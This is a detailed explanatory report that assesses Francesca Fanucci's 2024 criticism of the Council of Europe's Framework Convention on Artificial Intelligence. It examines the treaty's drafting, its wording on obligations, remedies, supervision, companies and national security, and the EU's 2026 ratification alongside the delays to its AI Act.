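# Francesca Fanucci's verdict on the Council of Europe's AI Convention

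## What Fanucci said about the treaty in 2024

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. As it opened for signature in September 2024, Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), told Reuters that the wording of its principles and obligations was "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised "serious questions about their legal certainty and effective enforceability". Her remarks appear in Voice of America's version of the Reuters story, *US, Britain, EU to sign first international AI treaty*.

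Legal certainty requires a rule to be clear enough that those it binds and those it protects know what it demands. A rule is enforceable if someone can compel a state or a company to follow it. A binding rule can still be weak on both counts. For example, if a treaty obliges a state to take suitable steps against some harm, it may be very hard to show that the state has broken that duty.

### The treaty and how it came about

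The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. Founded in 1949, it is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. It also oversees treaties on cybercrime and data protection that have spread beyond Europe, and it hoped its AI treaty would do the same.

A framework convention sets aims and principles and leaves each state to choose the laws and institutions that will meet them. More detailed agreements can follow, and a December 2023 draft from the Council of Europe included a recital that further instruments might supplement the treaty on specific issues. At a conference session in June 2024, David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, compared the treaty to a requirement that each country have a cat that catches mice, with the cat's colour and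 tail length left to the country. His remarks are recorded in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). Some breadth is therefore normal in a framework convention, and Fanucci's criticism counts against this treaty only if the text is vaguer or more hedged than a framework convention needs to be.

The treaty's breadth was also a choice. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute that draws on interviews with negotiators, Wade Hoxtell (2025) describes a trade-off between a precise treaty and one that many states would join. The European Commission and many EU governments put wide membership first. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pressed for flexibility.

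In September 2019, the Council of Europe set up an ad hoc committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The Committee on AI took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty and held its first plenary that April. According to Hoxtell, the talks started in earnest only in spring 2023, because Commission officials had slowed the process until EU governments gave the Commission a mandate. The 46 member states and the EU negotiated alongside 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. Companies, academics and civil-society groups attended as observers.

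On 15 March 2024 the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, announced that the text was final, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor disappointed with Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted it on 17 May. It opened for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, Lithuania. According to DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024), the first ten signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. A state that signs shows only that it intends to join, and agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty.

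### Fanucci's place in the talks

Fanucci is an Italian and British lawyer who has worked in international and EU law for more than 20 years, according to her Just Security author profile, *Francesca Fanucci*. In 2024 she was a senior legal advisor at ECNL. On the Committee on AI, she represented the Conference of INGOs, through which international non-governmental organisations take part in the Council of Europe's work. She had already represented the Conference in the preparatory committee before the negotiations began, according to a participants' list from the Council of Europe (2021).

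The Reuters story says she contributed to the drafting process alongside other civil-society groups. That is fair, but it could suggest a larger role than she had. The negotiating states kept all observers out of the group that drafted the text, and Hoxtell reports that the group's papers were confidential, which made it hard for non-governmental representatives to consult their members. The representatives did receive drafts for comment, at short notice, and often repeated their written points aloud in plenary to make sure delegations had noticed them. Officials defended the closed group as faster and more candid, and pointed to earlier leaks of states' positions.

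Observers still had some effect. Hoxtell credits civil society with helping to secure a duty to assess AI systems' impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with language on environmental assessments in the treaty's explanatory report. Civil society also won a condition on the national security exemption, the understanding that exempt activities still comply with international human rights law.

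Fanucci had spent years trying to change the treaty's text on behalf of organisations that had lost the arguments they cared about most. She knew the text and its alternatives better than almost any outside commentator, but she also had a stake in the outcome, so her description of the wording needs to be checked against the treaty.

### What civil society had asked for

The demands that ECNL and its allies made before adoption show what they were measuring the final text against. On 4 July 2023, with a consolidated draft about to appear, civil-society participants wrote to the Committee's chair and secretariat. The letter, reproduced in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), had four main requests:

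- a binding treaty with a broad definition of AI and no blanket exemptions, for instance for defence or national security;
- mandatory, public impact assessments for AI systems that public bodies deploy or that otherwise carry high risk;
- clear criteria for prohibiting unacceptable systems;
- effective redress, independent oversight and mechanisms to enforce the treaty.

The signatories also regretted their exclusion from the drafting group. Angela Müller published the joint statement in *Battle in Strasbourg* for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The statement's eleven signatories included the Conference of INGOs, and ECNL collected further endorsements.

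The Conference argued the national security point in more detail in a separate statement, which ECNL published before the treaty's adoption. It noted that the European Convention on Human Rights, which every Council of Europe member must ratify, has no blanket exemption for national security. Under that convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict certain rights on security grounds, but only where the law expressly provides for the restriction and it is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. By this reasoning, a treaty that exempted national security entirely would hold states to a lower standard than they had already accepted. The Conference suggested two alternatives. Negotiators could either not mention national security in the text, so that national courts would balance it against rights in the usual way, or name it as a legitimate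 ground for restrictions, subject to the usual tests of legality and proportionality. Seven other observer organisations endorsed the statement.

By early 2024 the campaign had narrowed to two demands. On 25 January the European Broadcasting Union joined a coalition calling on negotiators to cover both the public and the private sector and to reject blanket national security exemptions, according to EBU's *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024). ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), subtitled "Do not water down our rights", made the same two demands on 5 March, days before the last negotiating session. About a hundred organisations signed it, including ECNL and the Conference of INGOs, but Fanucci is not listed among the individual signatories. The signatories warned that a treaty without firm rules for companies would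 give companies a "blank check".

By then, the headline demands no longer included redress, impact assessments or prohibitions. The coalition was presumably concentrating on the two points still in dispute, both of which had alarmed it in the published draft.

### From adoption to signature

On 6 June 2024, ECNL gave its first verdict on the adopted text in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024). The statement has no named author, and ECNL issued it as representative of the Conference of INGOs. It is therefore an institutional position, and none of its wording can safely be attributed to Fanucci, even if she likely contributed to it.

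ECNL objected first that the treaty lets states exclude AI systems that serve national security, and second that its general principles omit the preservation of health and the environment. Its third objection, the closest to what Fanucci later told Reuters, was that "imprecise language on States' obligations" raised serious questions about legal certainty and concerns about enforceability and effectiveness. ECNL also criticized the "double standards" between the public and private sectors, and commitments so vague that they turned rights into general principles.

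ECNL also maintained that better wording had been available, pointing to amendments from a committee of the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE). In its spring 2024 report, the committee regretted that the draft failed to cover public and private actors equally, and proposed improvements. But it was less critical than ECNL. It was satisfied that the draft reflected most of the ethical principles the Assembly had endorsed, and it expected reporting duties and peer pressure to bring progress over time.

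ECNL said negotiators had "blatantly ignored" all calls for protection without blanket exemptions, equal treatment of the public and private sectors, and precise commitments. ECNL did lose on those demands, but "blatantly ignored" is too strong as a description of civil society's influence on the whole text, given the impact assessments and the condition on the security exemption that Hoxtell describes.

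A shorter version, *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), appeared on 10 July as a guest article by ECNL for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups to which ECNL belongs. It repeats the objections on national security, health and the environment, and imprecise language almost word for word, but leaves out the complaint about companies. ECNL most likely cut that complaint for length and had not changed its mind, since it had been one of the two demands in March and came back in September.

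Neither text gives the treaty much credit for being the first of its kind. The June statement does not mention this, and the July article notes it in its opening line before finding that the result fell short of its goals. ECNL wrote that it "cannot fully rejoice", but it did not reject the treaty or urge governments to stay away from it. In both texts it promised to follow what states did next and to work for the treaty's "strongest possible implementation", and in the June statement it expressly extended this promise to signature and ratification. These commitments suggest that ECNL saw some value in the Convention.

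Fanucci's remarks to Reuters in September are the only ones on the adopted treaty that news reports attribute to her by name. The only direct quotations in the VOA version are the words "watered down", the sentence on overbreadth and caveats, and a closing comment, "This double standard is disappointing." The reporter paraphrased the rest, including the description of the treaty as a broad set of principles and the two flaws she singled out, the exemptions for national security and the lighter scrutiny of private companies. The comment about a double standard comes straight after that paraphrase and most probably refers to companies, because ECNL had used the same expression in June for the gap between the public and private sectors.

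Fanucci's main criticism in September went a little further than ECNL's in June. ECNL had objected to imprecise language about what states must do. Fanucci criticized the principles as well as the obligations, and identified two defects, overbroad provisions and caveats. An overbroad provision is so general that a reader cannot tell what would satisfy it, while a caveat may qualify a clear duty until little of it remains. She spoke of "serious questions" but did not say that the Convention was unenforceable, so summaries that attribute that claim to her overstate her position. The remarks Reuters published do not mention health or the environment, which were prominent in both ECNL texts.

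DW repeated the quotation on 5 September, crediting Reuters but leaving out the sentence on the double standard. It also repeated Reuters' error that the Council of Europe has 47 members. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* used the main sentence without mentioning Reuters, then offered the national security clause as "a prime example of her concerns". Its writer, Kevin Townsend, also contrasted the treaty's language for public authorities, to whose activities states "shall apply" the Convention, with its looser language for private actors. Both points fit what Reuters had paraphrased, but there is no sign that Fanucci picked out these provisions for him. His conclusion, that the treaty cannot achieve its purpose, is also harsher than anything she is on record as saying. All three articles draw on the same remarks, so together they are no stronger evidence of her views than the Reuters report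 alone.

### Remedies and later remarks

Fanucci's criticism in 2024 concerned legal certainty and enforceability, and ECNL's also concerned effectiveness. Neither her published remarks nor the two ECNL texts of 2024 mention remedies, which are what a person whose rights were violated can obtain, such as a review, a reversal of the decision or compensation. The July 2023 letter came closest, with its request for "effective redress mechanisms" about eight months before the text was final. The adopted Convention contains provisions on remedies, which may be why the subject was no longer raised.

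The last record of Fanucci speaking publicly about the Convention is from 4 November 2024, when she and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now addressed a roundtable for the UK Parliament. ECNL's *UK to regulate artificial intelligence* (2024) reports the event without quoting her. ECNL's advice to the legislators closely matches its complaints about the treaty. It recommended that they cover all AI systems without blanket exemptions, deal with national security through specific safeguards, and place clear procedural obligations on both public and private bodies.

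The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for the Committee on AI's November 2025 plenary lists Simon Mathijssen, rather than Fanucci, as the representative of the Conference of INGOs. Neither Fanucci nor ECNL appears on the list. She remains at ECNL, whose *Team* page lists her as Head of Law and Policy. The European Union ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No public reaction to the ratification from Fanucci or ECNL has come to light.

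## What the treaty's wording requires and how it can be enforced

Fanucci's criticism mainly concerns Articles 4 to 16 of the Convention, which set out states' duties, and the later articles on supervision. The Convention gives individuals no rights that they can claim directly. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report (2024) comments on the treaty article by article. It is the best public guide to what the negotiators meant, because states' positions in the talks remain confidential, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

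### General obligations and principles

The treaty's duties vary in strength. Articles 4 and 5 contain general obligations, and Articles 7 to 13 contain the principles. Under Article 6, each Party carries out the principles in a manner appropriate to its own legal system.

| Article | Subject | Duty of each Party |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human rights | Have measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations |
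| 5 | Democratic institutions and processes | Have measures that seek to protect them |
| 7 | Dignity and autonomy | Have measures to respect them |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Have measures to ensure adequate requirements, suited to context and risk |
| 9 | Accountability | Have measures to ensure it for adverse impacts |
| 10 | Equality | Have measures with a view to ensuring it, and measures aimed at overcoming inequalities |
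| 11 | Privacy and personal data | Have measures to ensure their protection |
| 12 | Reliability | Take measures, as appropriate, to promote it |
| 13 | Safe innovation | No firm duty, only a call to enable supervised testing, as appropriate |

Articles 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 impose firm obligations. Article 5 arguably requires only that a state's measures have the right aim, and it is hard to see how a state could breach Article 13.

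Even the firm duties leave states a lot of discretion. Each Party must "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the Council of Europe's commentary, existing measures may be enough. The measures may also be administrative, including non-binding guidance and circulars. The commentary describes the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that they can apply in rapidly changing contexts. Article 7 is the best example of what Fanucci called overbroad. The commentary explains that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", but a ministry could not tell from this whether a particular scoring system was lawful.

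Officials have not disputed that the text is abstract. PACE attributed the draft's "very general and abstract provisions" to the negotiating states' diverse legal and political traditions. Jasper Finke, who led Germany's delegation, stressed the lack of time. Speaking in a personal capacity at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), he said negotiators had had about a year and a half and conceded that the result was not perfect.

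The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the treaty more than the references to domestic law do, because it usually leaves the state to judge what is appropriate. Several articles refer to domestic law, but the Explanatory Report largely prevents states with weak laws from using these references as a loophole. It states that they do not excuse a state from its international obligations, and that they matter only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does. Article 21 also preserves all existing rights.

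ECNL singled out the treaty's caveat "seek to ensure". It opened its June 2024 statement by remarking that it can be wiser to "seek to ensure" a lame duck tomorrow than to cheer an empty eggshell now, reversing the proverb that an egg today is better than a hen tomorrow. The joke is a fair criticism of Article 5 and of three later provisions that use the same phrase, on notifying people that they are dealing with AI, on addressing adverse impacts and on public consultation. It is less fair to the principles, none of which contains the phrase.

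The drafts suggest that a framework convention did not have to be this hedged. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that July, would have required states to take "the necessary measures to ensure" that nobody used AI to undermine democratic institutions. By December, in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this had become measures that "seek to ensure" it. The December draft also had "that seek" in brackets, as an open option, in the articles on accountability and privacy, but negotiators later dropped it from both. It is less clear whether enough states would have accepted firmer wording on democracy, since the July wording was a proposal by the committee's chair that the delegations had not yet discussed.

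### Health and the environment

ECNL is right that the principles omit health and the environment. The January 2023 draft, which the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen reproduced, had an article on preserving public health and the environment. The July draft dropped this article and mentioned the environment only under risk assessment. In December an article on preserving health returned, with "and the environment" in brackets because delegations had not agreed on those words. The final text has no article on either. An undated summary of press coverage, Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, also reports the removal, but no public record shows which states wanted it or why.

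The remaining references to human health and the environment do not create a duty to protect either. The preamble encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to human health and the environment, and Article 19 lists environmental implications among the matters for public consultation. The Explanatory Report adds that risk assessments can, where appropriate, take account of the need for a healthy and sustainable environment.

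Global Partners Digital (2024), another civil-society organisation, noticed the same gap as ECNL. It regretted that the treaty has no separate provisions on labour, health and the environment, but still considered the treaty a much-needed effort. The omission narrows what the treaty protects but has little effect on legal certainty, and Article 4 still covers harm to health that violates human rights.

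### Remedies and procedural safeguards

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies, and only in ways consistent with their legal systems. It therefore mostly restates existing law.

The second paragraph is more specific. States must ensure that relevant information is documented about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that authorised bodies and, where appropriate, affected people receive it. The information must be enough for those people to contest decisions that the systems made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

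Article 15 also requires effective procedural guarantees for people when an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. The Explanatory Report gives human review of a decision as an example, but the treaty does not mention it. States must seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with AI.

The words "significantly" and "substantially" set thresholds, and the Explanatory Report lets each state decide when a case meets them. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, objects in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this creates two tiers of harm. Human rights law generally entitles a person to a remedy for a minor interference as well as a serious one. Article 21 should protect those existing remedies, so in practice people with minor cases would lose only the extra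 information that Article 14 would have provided.

Earlier drafts had gone further. Stoyanova finds that the first, from June 2022, contained rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know that one was dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft kept only the last of these as an explicit right, along with the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead. This change gives some support to ECNL's complaint that negotiators had turned rights into principles. In a July 2023 statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), civil-society groups had asked for rights to remain rights. The new, AI-specific rights did not survive intact, though existing human rights did.

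Mina Narayanan, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, viewed these articles more favourably, though she was sceptical of the treaty overall and called it "light on details". GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first "binding" treaty on AI* paraphrases her as finding the attempts to provide legal recourse, including ways to complain and to contest AI decisions, somewhat novel. Her point counts against any claim that the whole treaty is empty, because a state would be in clear breach if it had no complaint procedure or kept all information from the people affected. But these provisions are not enforceable just because they are novel, and they are not very new in Europe. The Council of Europe's own data protection convention, as modernised in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing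 without having their views considered.

### Risk management and HUDERIA

Article 16 requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Consulting affected people and testing a system before its first use are required only "where appropriate".

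The treaty requires very little on prohibitions. A state must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it may choose a milder response. The July 2023 draft would have required states to set up mechanisms for bans or other measures. The treaty also lacks the clear criteria for prohibiting systems that civil society had asked for.

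The Committee on AI has developed a method for these assessments, called HUDERIA, which covers risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* page. Jordi Ascensi-Sala, who led Andorra's delegation, explained it at the session that Digital Watch recorded. Assessors start with the context in which a system is developed and used, and consult the people it may affect. They then consider the scale and scope of possible harm, its probability and whether it is reversible. For a system that screens benefit claims, they might ask how badly a wrongful refusal would hurt a claimant, how many claimants it could affect, how often errors are likely and whether later payment would undo the damage.

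HUDERIA could considerably reduce the uncertainty about Article 16 because it gives a town council or small company a procedure to follow. But it is not binding, so a state does not breach the Convention merely by ignoring it.

### Whether abstract duties are weaker duties

Stoyanova argues that the Convention's abstract approach does not necessarily weaken its obligations. Her main evidence is a comparison with the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and places heavier duties on high-risk ones. The Act lists sensitive areas such as asylum, but a system used in one of them can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Such exceptions are ambiguous and open to dispute. The Convention has no risk classes, so nobody can avoid its general duties by arguing that a system belongs in a lower one.

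Stoyanova's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that more detailed rules always protect people better. It is a weaker reply to Fanucci, because a duty can apply to every system and still leave a state unsure what to do. Stoyanova also acknowledges that her comparison leaves out the practices the AI Act bans outright, and she finds that the word "significantly" causes the same problem in the Convention's Article 14 as it does in the Act.

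A second possible reply is that human rights law supplies the missing detail. The Explanatory Report relies on this idea, noting that each Party already has a detailed legal regime of human rights protection. Stoyanova doubts that this regime can yet provide much detail about AI. When she wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not decided a case on harm from AI. Its closest judgments concerned mass surveillance, data retention and facial recognition. She expects the Convention's principles to help shape human rights law, because the Court often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. For example, respect for autonomy might come to include a right to refuse an AI decision in some contexts. Future judgments of this kind would make the principles more precise, but they cannot guide a state that has to comply now.

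Stoyanova largely agrees with Fanucci that the treaty's wording is unclear. The treaty refers to "risks", "adverse impacts", "violations" and the "potential to interfere" with human rights without explaining how they relate, and she concludes that this makes states' obligations less clear. She makes a similar point about Article 4. The Explanatory Report calls the duty to comply with human rights law an obligation of result, but courts do not find a violation every time harm occurs. They also consider what the state knew and whether it acted reasonably.

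### Supervision and disputes

The Convention has no court of its own, and no international body can hear an individual's complaint under it. Supervision depends on state reports, meetings of the Parties and national oversight bodies.

Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and addresses risks from private actors. The Conference consists of representatives of the same states and decides the form of the reports. The Parties must consult periodically, but the Conference has no fixed timetable. Under Article 23, it can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not legally binding, though according to the Explanatory Report, states should consider them in good faith. The Conference cannot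 order a state to change its practice or fine it for a breach.

The Conference of the Parties' rules of procedure could strengthen or weaken this reporting system. The Parties must adopt them by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and the Conference may propose ways to bring in outside expertise. The treaty does not guarantee that independent experts will review the reports. The Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities provides for a committee of such experts, so the choice of a framework convention does not by itself explain why this treaty lacks one.

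The treaty is firmer on national oversight, at least in its wording. Article 26 requires every Party to have at least one effective mechanism that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. States can give the job to existing bodies, such as data protection authorities. Under the Explanatory Report, oversight functions can also sit within government bodies if they are sufficiently distant from those they supervise. Stoyanova notes that the report does not mention distance from private companies. By her account of the drafts, negotiators also replaced "national supervisory authorities", whose procedures could have led to bans on AI systems, with the looser term "oversight mechanisms". The final text does not require these mechanisms to be able to decide individual complaints.

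If two Parties disagree about the treaty, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference. They could agree to go to arbitration or an international court, but neither can force the other to. Many treaties work this way, and a breach remains a breach of international law even if no judge rules on it. But in practice, another government would have to care enough about a state's use of AI to raise the matter.

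### An example: a refused benefit

Suppose a public authority in a Party state refuses a woman housing benefit because its AI system flagged her claim as suspicious. The Convention applies in full to public authorities, and the Explanatory Report names welfare benefits as an area where harm from AI could become a human rights violation.

Before the authority used the system, the state should have had measures in place to assess and reduce its risks. The woman may not know that an AI system was involved, because the duty to notify people covers direct interaction, such as a chat with a government chatbot, and she may have dealt only with a form and an official. Article 14 could still entitle her to information, but only where communicating it is "appropriate and applicable". Stoyanova finds no clear and straightforward duty to tell people that a system was used.

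If the state accepts that the system could significantly affect human rights and that it substantially informed the refusal, the woman should receive enough information to contest the decision. The state must also give her an effective way to complain. If the system significantly affected her enjoyment of human rights, she should also have procedural safeguards, which may include human review.

The claimant depends heavily on national law, which determines whether she is entitled to the benefit, how long she has to appeal, whether a court can order payment or compensation, and whether she can cite the Convention in court at all. Even where national courts apply treaties directly, an article that requires a state to adopt measures may be too general to decide her claim. If the system miscalculated her income, she may have a strong appeal under benefits law even if her human rights were not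 violated.

She could also use the European Convention on Human Rights, but only if the state is a member of the Council of Europe. That Convention does not guarantee a housing benefit, but the refusal might involve discrimination, an unjustified interference with her private life or an unfair hearing. After exhausting the remedies at home, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state and can include compensation. She would have to show a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Court cannot hear a claim that the state broke the AI Convention.

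## What states have done about companies, national security and ratification

Fanucci's charge of a double standard accurately describes Article 3, which treats companies more lightly than public authorities. But the article also lets each state remove the difference. Three signatories have declared what they will do about companies, and of these only the European Union has ratified the treaty.

### Companies under Article 3

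Each Party "shall apply" the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty therefore applies in full to a company that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires a Party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose.

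Each Party must file a declaration, when it signs or ratifies, on how it will address AI risks from companies. It can apply Chapters II to VI to companies, which would subject them to the same principles, remedies and risk management as public bodies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". A Party may amend its declaration at any time, so a government that chose to apply those chapters could later reverse that choice. Its existing human rights obligations remain under either option.

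Human rights law binds states, so it is normal for it to treat states and companies somewhat differently. It also requires states to protect people from harm by private actors, so a government that ignored discriminatory recruiters might already be in breach of it. The main difficulty is working out what "other appropriate measures" requires. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists write that neither the treaty nor its Explanatory Report clarifies this. They argue that the gap can damage the certainty and predictability of the law. Fanucci's complaint about legal certainty is hard to answer for this clause.

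The clause was a compromise. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them.

### The three declarations

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the three declarations. Norway made the simplest one when it signed on 5 September 2024, declaring that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. None of the other first signatories did the same that day, and Babická and Giacomin urged them to follow Norway's example.

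Ukraine, which signed on 15 May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures". Its declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3 and names no law, authority or measure.

The EU filed its declaration when it ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026. It says it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies through its AI Act, and that other EU law may contribute. The declaration refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The Convention's phrase, "activities within the lifecycle", is wider, so a system that a European company develops only for export may fall outside the EU's commitment.

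The other 18 signatories have not filed a declaration, and they do not have to until they ratify. They include all four states that reportedly wanted to leave companies out, so it is too early to conclude from Norway and the EU that most states will choose the fuller option.

### A hiring tool under each declaration

Suppose a private supermarket chain uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the tool places a 58-year-old man near the bottom. He suspects that it penalises older people. Suppose also that the Convention is in force where he applied.

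The applicant probably could not sue the chain for breaching the Convention, whichever of the three declarations applied. The treaty places duties on states, and the law firm Bär & Karrer, in *No Swiss AI Act*, interprets it as not binding private parties directly. His position therefore depends on the national or EU law that implements the treaty.

Norway would need measures to ensure that hiring tools respect equality and that someone assesses their risks. The safeguards on information and complaints would apply under the same thresholds as for the refused housing benefit. Norway will probably rely on the EU's rules for much of this. In the Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, a minister said that Norwegian companies would follow the same AI rules as the rest of Europe. The government opened consultation on a draft law in June 2025 and planned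 for it to take effect in summer 2026, according to SVW's *Norway's new AI Act*.

Ukraine would have to address the risk of discriminatory hiring tools, but it could try to do so with binding rules, guidance for employers or a recruiters' code of conduct. The applicant could not learn from Ukraine's declaration whether the chain had to test its tool or tell him anything about it. He would have to rely on whatever protection against discrimination Ukrainian law already gave him.

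The EU's AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. It requires the tool's developer to manage risks and make human oversight possible, and also places duties on the employer. These rules are much more precise than the Convention's, and public authorities can enforce them. Once they apply, they will largely resolve Fanucci's concern about legal certainty in a case like this one.

### The delay to the AI Act

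The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Rules for AI embedded in products will follow in August 2028. *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*, a notice from the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, confirms that the 2027 date covers systems used in employment. The supermarket's applicant would therefore wait another 16 months for the protection the EU's declaration relies on.

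The EU knew about the delay when it ratified. The Council of the EU records that the governments and the European Parliament had agreed on the new timetable in early May, about a week earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The declaration does not mention any of this. The EU has not breached the Convention, which is not yet in force. But if the treaty takes effect before December 2027, the EU will have obligations under it while its main means of implementing them is still partly suspended.

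In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU attribute the changes to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also maintain that the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve. That may be true of the eventual rules, but it does not help people who apply for jobs before those rules apply.

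These applicants have other protection, since EU law already prohibits age discrimination in employment and data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means. For now, they lack the preventive part of the AI Act. If the developer had to test and document the tool before selling it, the bias might never affect them, and if it did, it would be easier to prove.

The 2026 amendments also changed other rules that overlap with the Convention:

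- The EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. The Convention itself requires no bans.
- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI. They must take measures to support that understanding, a softening much like the one in the Convention's drafts.
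- National authorities have until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", the supervised testing environments that Article 13 of the Convention encourages.
- A developer who argues that a listed system is not really high-risk has less to register, but must still document the argument and show it to authorities on request.

### Implementation through EU law alone

The EU has decided not to pass separate legislation for the Convention. Under Article 3 of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Council of the EU, which is made up of the 27 member states' governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, reasoned that the Convention and the AI Act largely coincide.

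This decision partly answers Fanucci's criticism and partly supports it. EU law supplies what the treaty lacks, including regulators who can investigate and fine companies. But the treaty then adds little to what people in the EU already have, and the EU can reduce or postpone the treaty's protection for them by amending its own law. Other Parties could object that the amended law no longer satisfied Chapters II to VI, but they would have to rely on principles that the drafters deliberately kept general.

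### National security, defence and research

Under Article 3, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the treaty altogether, with no such condition. Research on systems not yet available for use is also outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

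Babická and Giacomin call the security exemption a blanket one and warn that states may use it to avoid their human rights obligations. Like the Conference of INGOs, they contrast it with the case-by-case test in European human rights law. "Blanket" is slightly too strong, because existing human rights law still applies. A security service that used AI for unlawful surveillance would still violate the European Convention on Human Rights. But the AI treaty would not require its government to assess the system's risks, document its use or report on it. These duties matter most where secrecy keeps people from learning that a system has affected them.

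The authors' objection to the research exemption is weaker. They argue that it rules out early checks, so developers can build systems that violate human rights by default. The exception for testing partly answers this, since the Convention would apply to a trial of face recognition on a real crowd. But they are right that the text does not set out how to identify potentially harmful research.

On defence, the drafters drew on the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. Babická and Giacomin reply that the organisation's human rights rules still apply in wartime, and that the European Convention on Human Rights has an article on suspending some rights in war. They also point out that people often find civilian uses for military technology later. The AI Convention could apply to those uses, but developers would already have made the main design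 choices without it.

The EU has interpreted the security exemption more broadly than the treaty's wording supports. The preamble to the Council of the EU's decision describes national security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention". Article 3 does exclude defence, but it lets each Party choose whether to apply the treaty to national security activities.

In the same preamble, the Council instructs the European Commission, which will represent the EU in the Conference of the Parties, to refrain from "discussing or taking any position" on national security activities because, it says, EU law makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But the Council also wants the EU to join the Convention without its member states, which would leave no one in the Conference to answer for how 27 European governments use AI for national security. Other Parties could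 raise the subject, and the European Court of Human Rights could still hear cases, but the treaty's own supervision would hardly cover these activities. This is the best evidence so far for ECNL's objection to the security exemption.

### Signatures and ratifications

By 23 October 2026, when Overheid.nl stored its record, 20 states and the EU had signed the Convention.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
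|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States |
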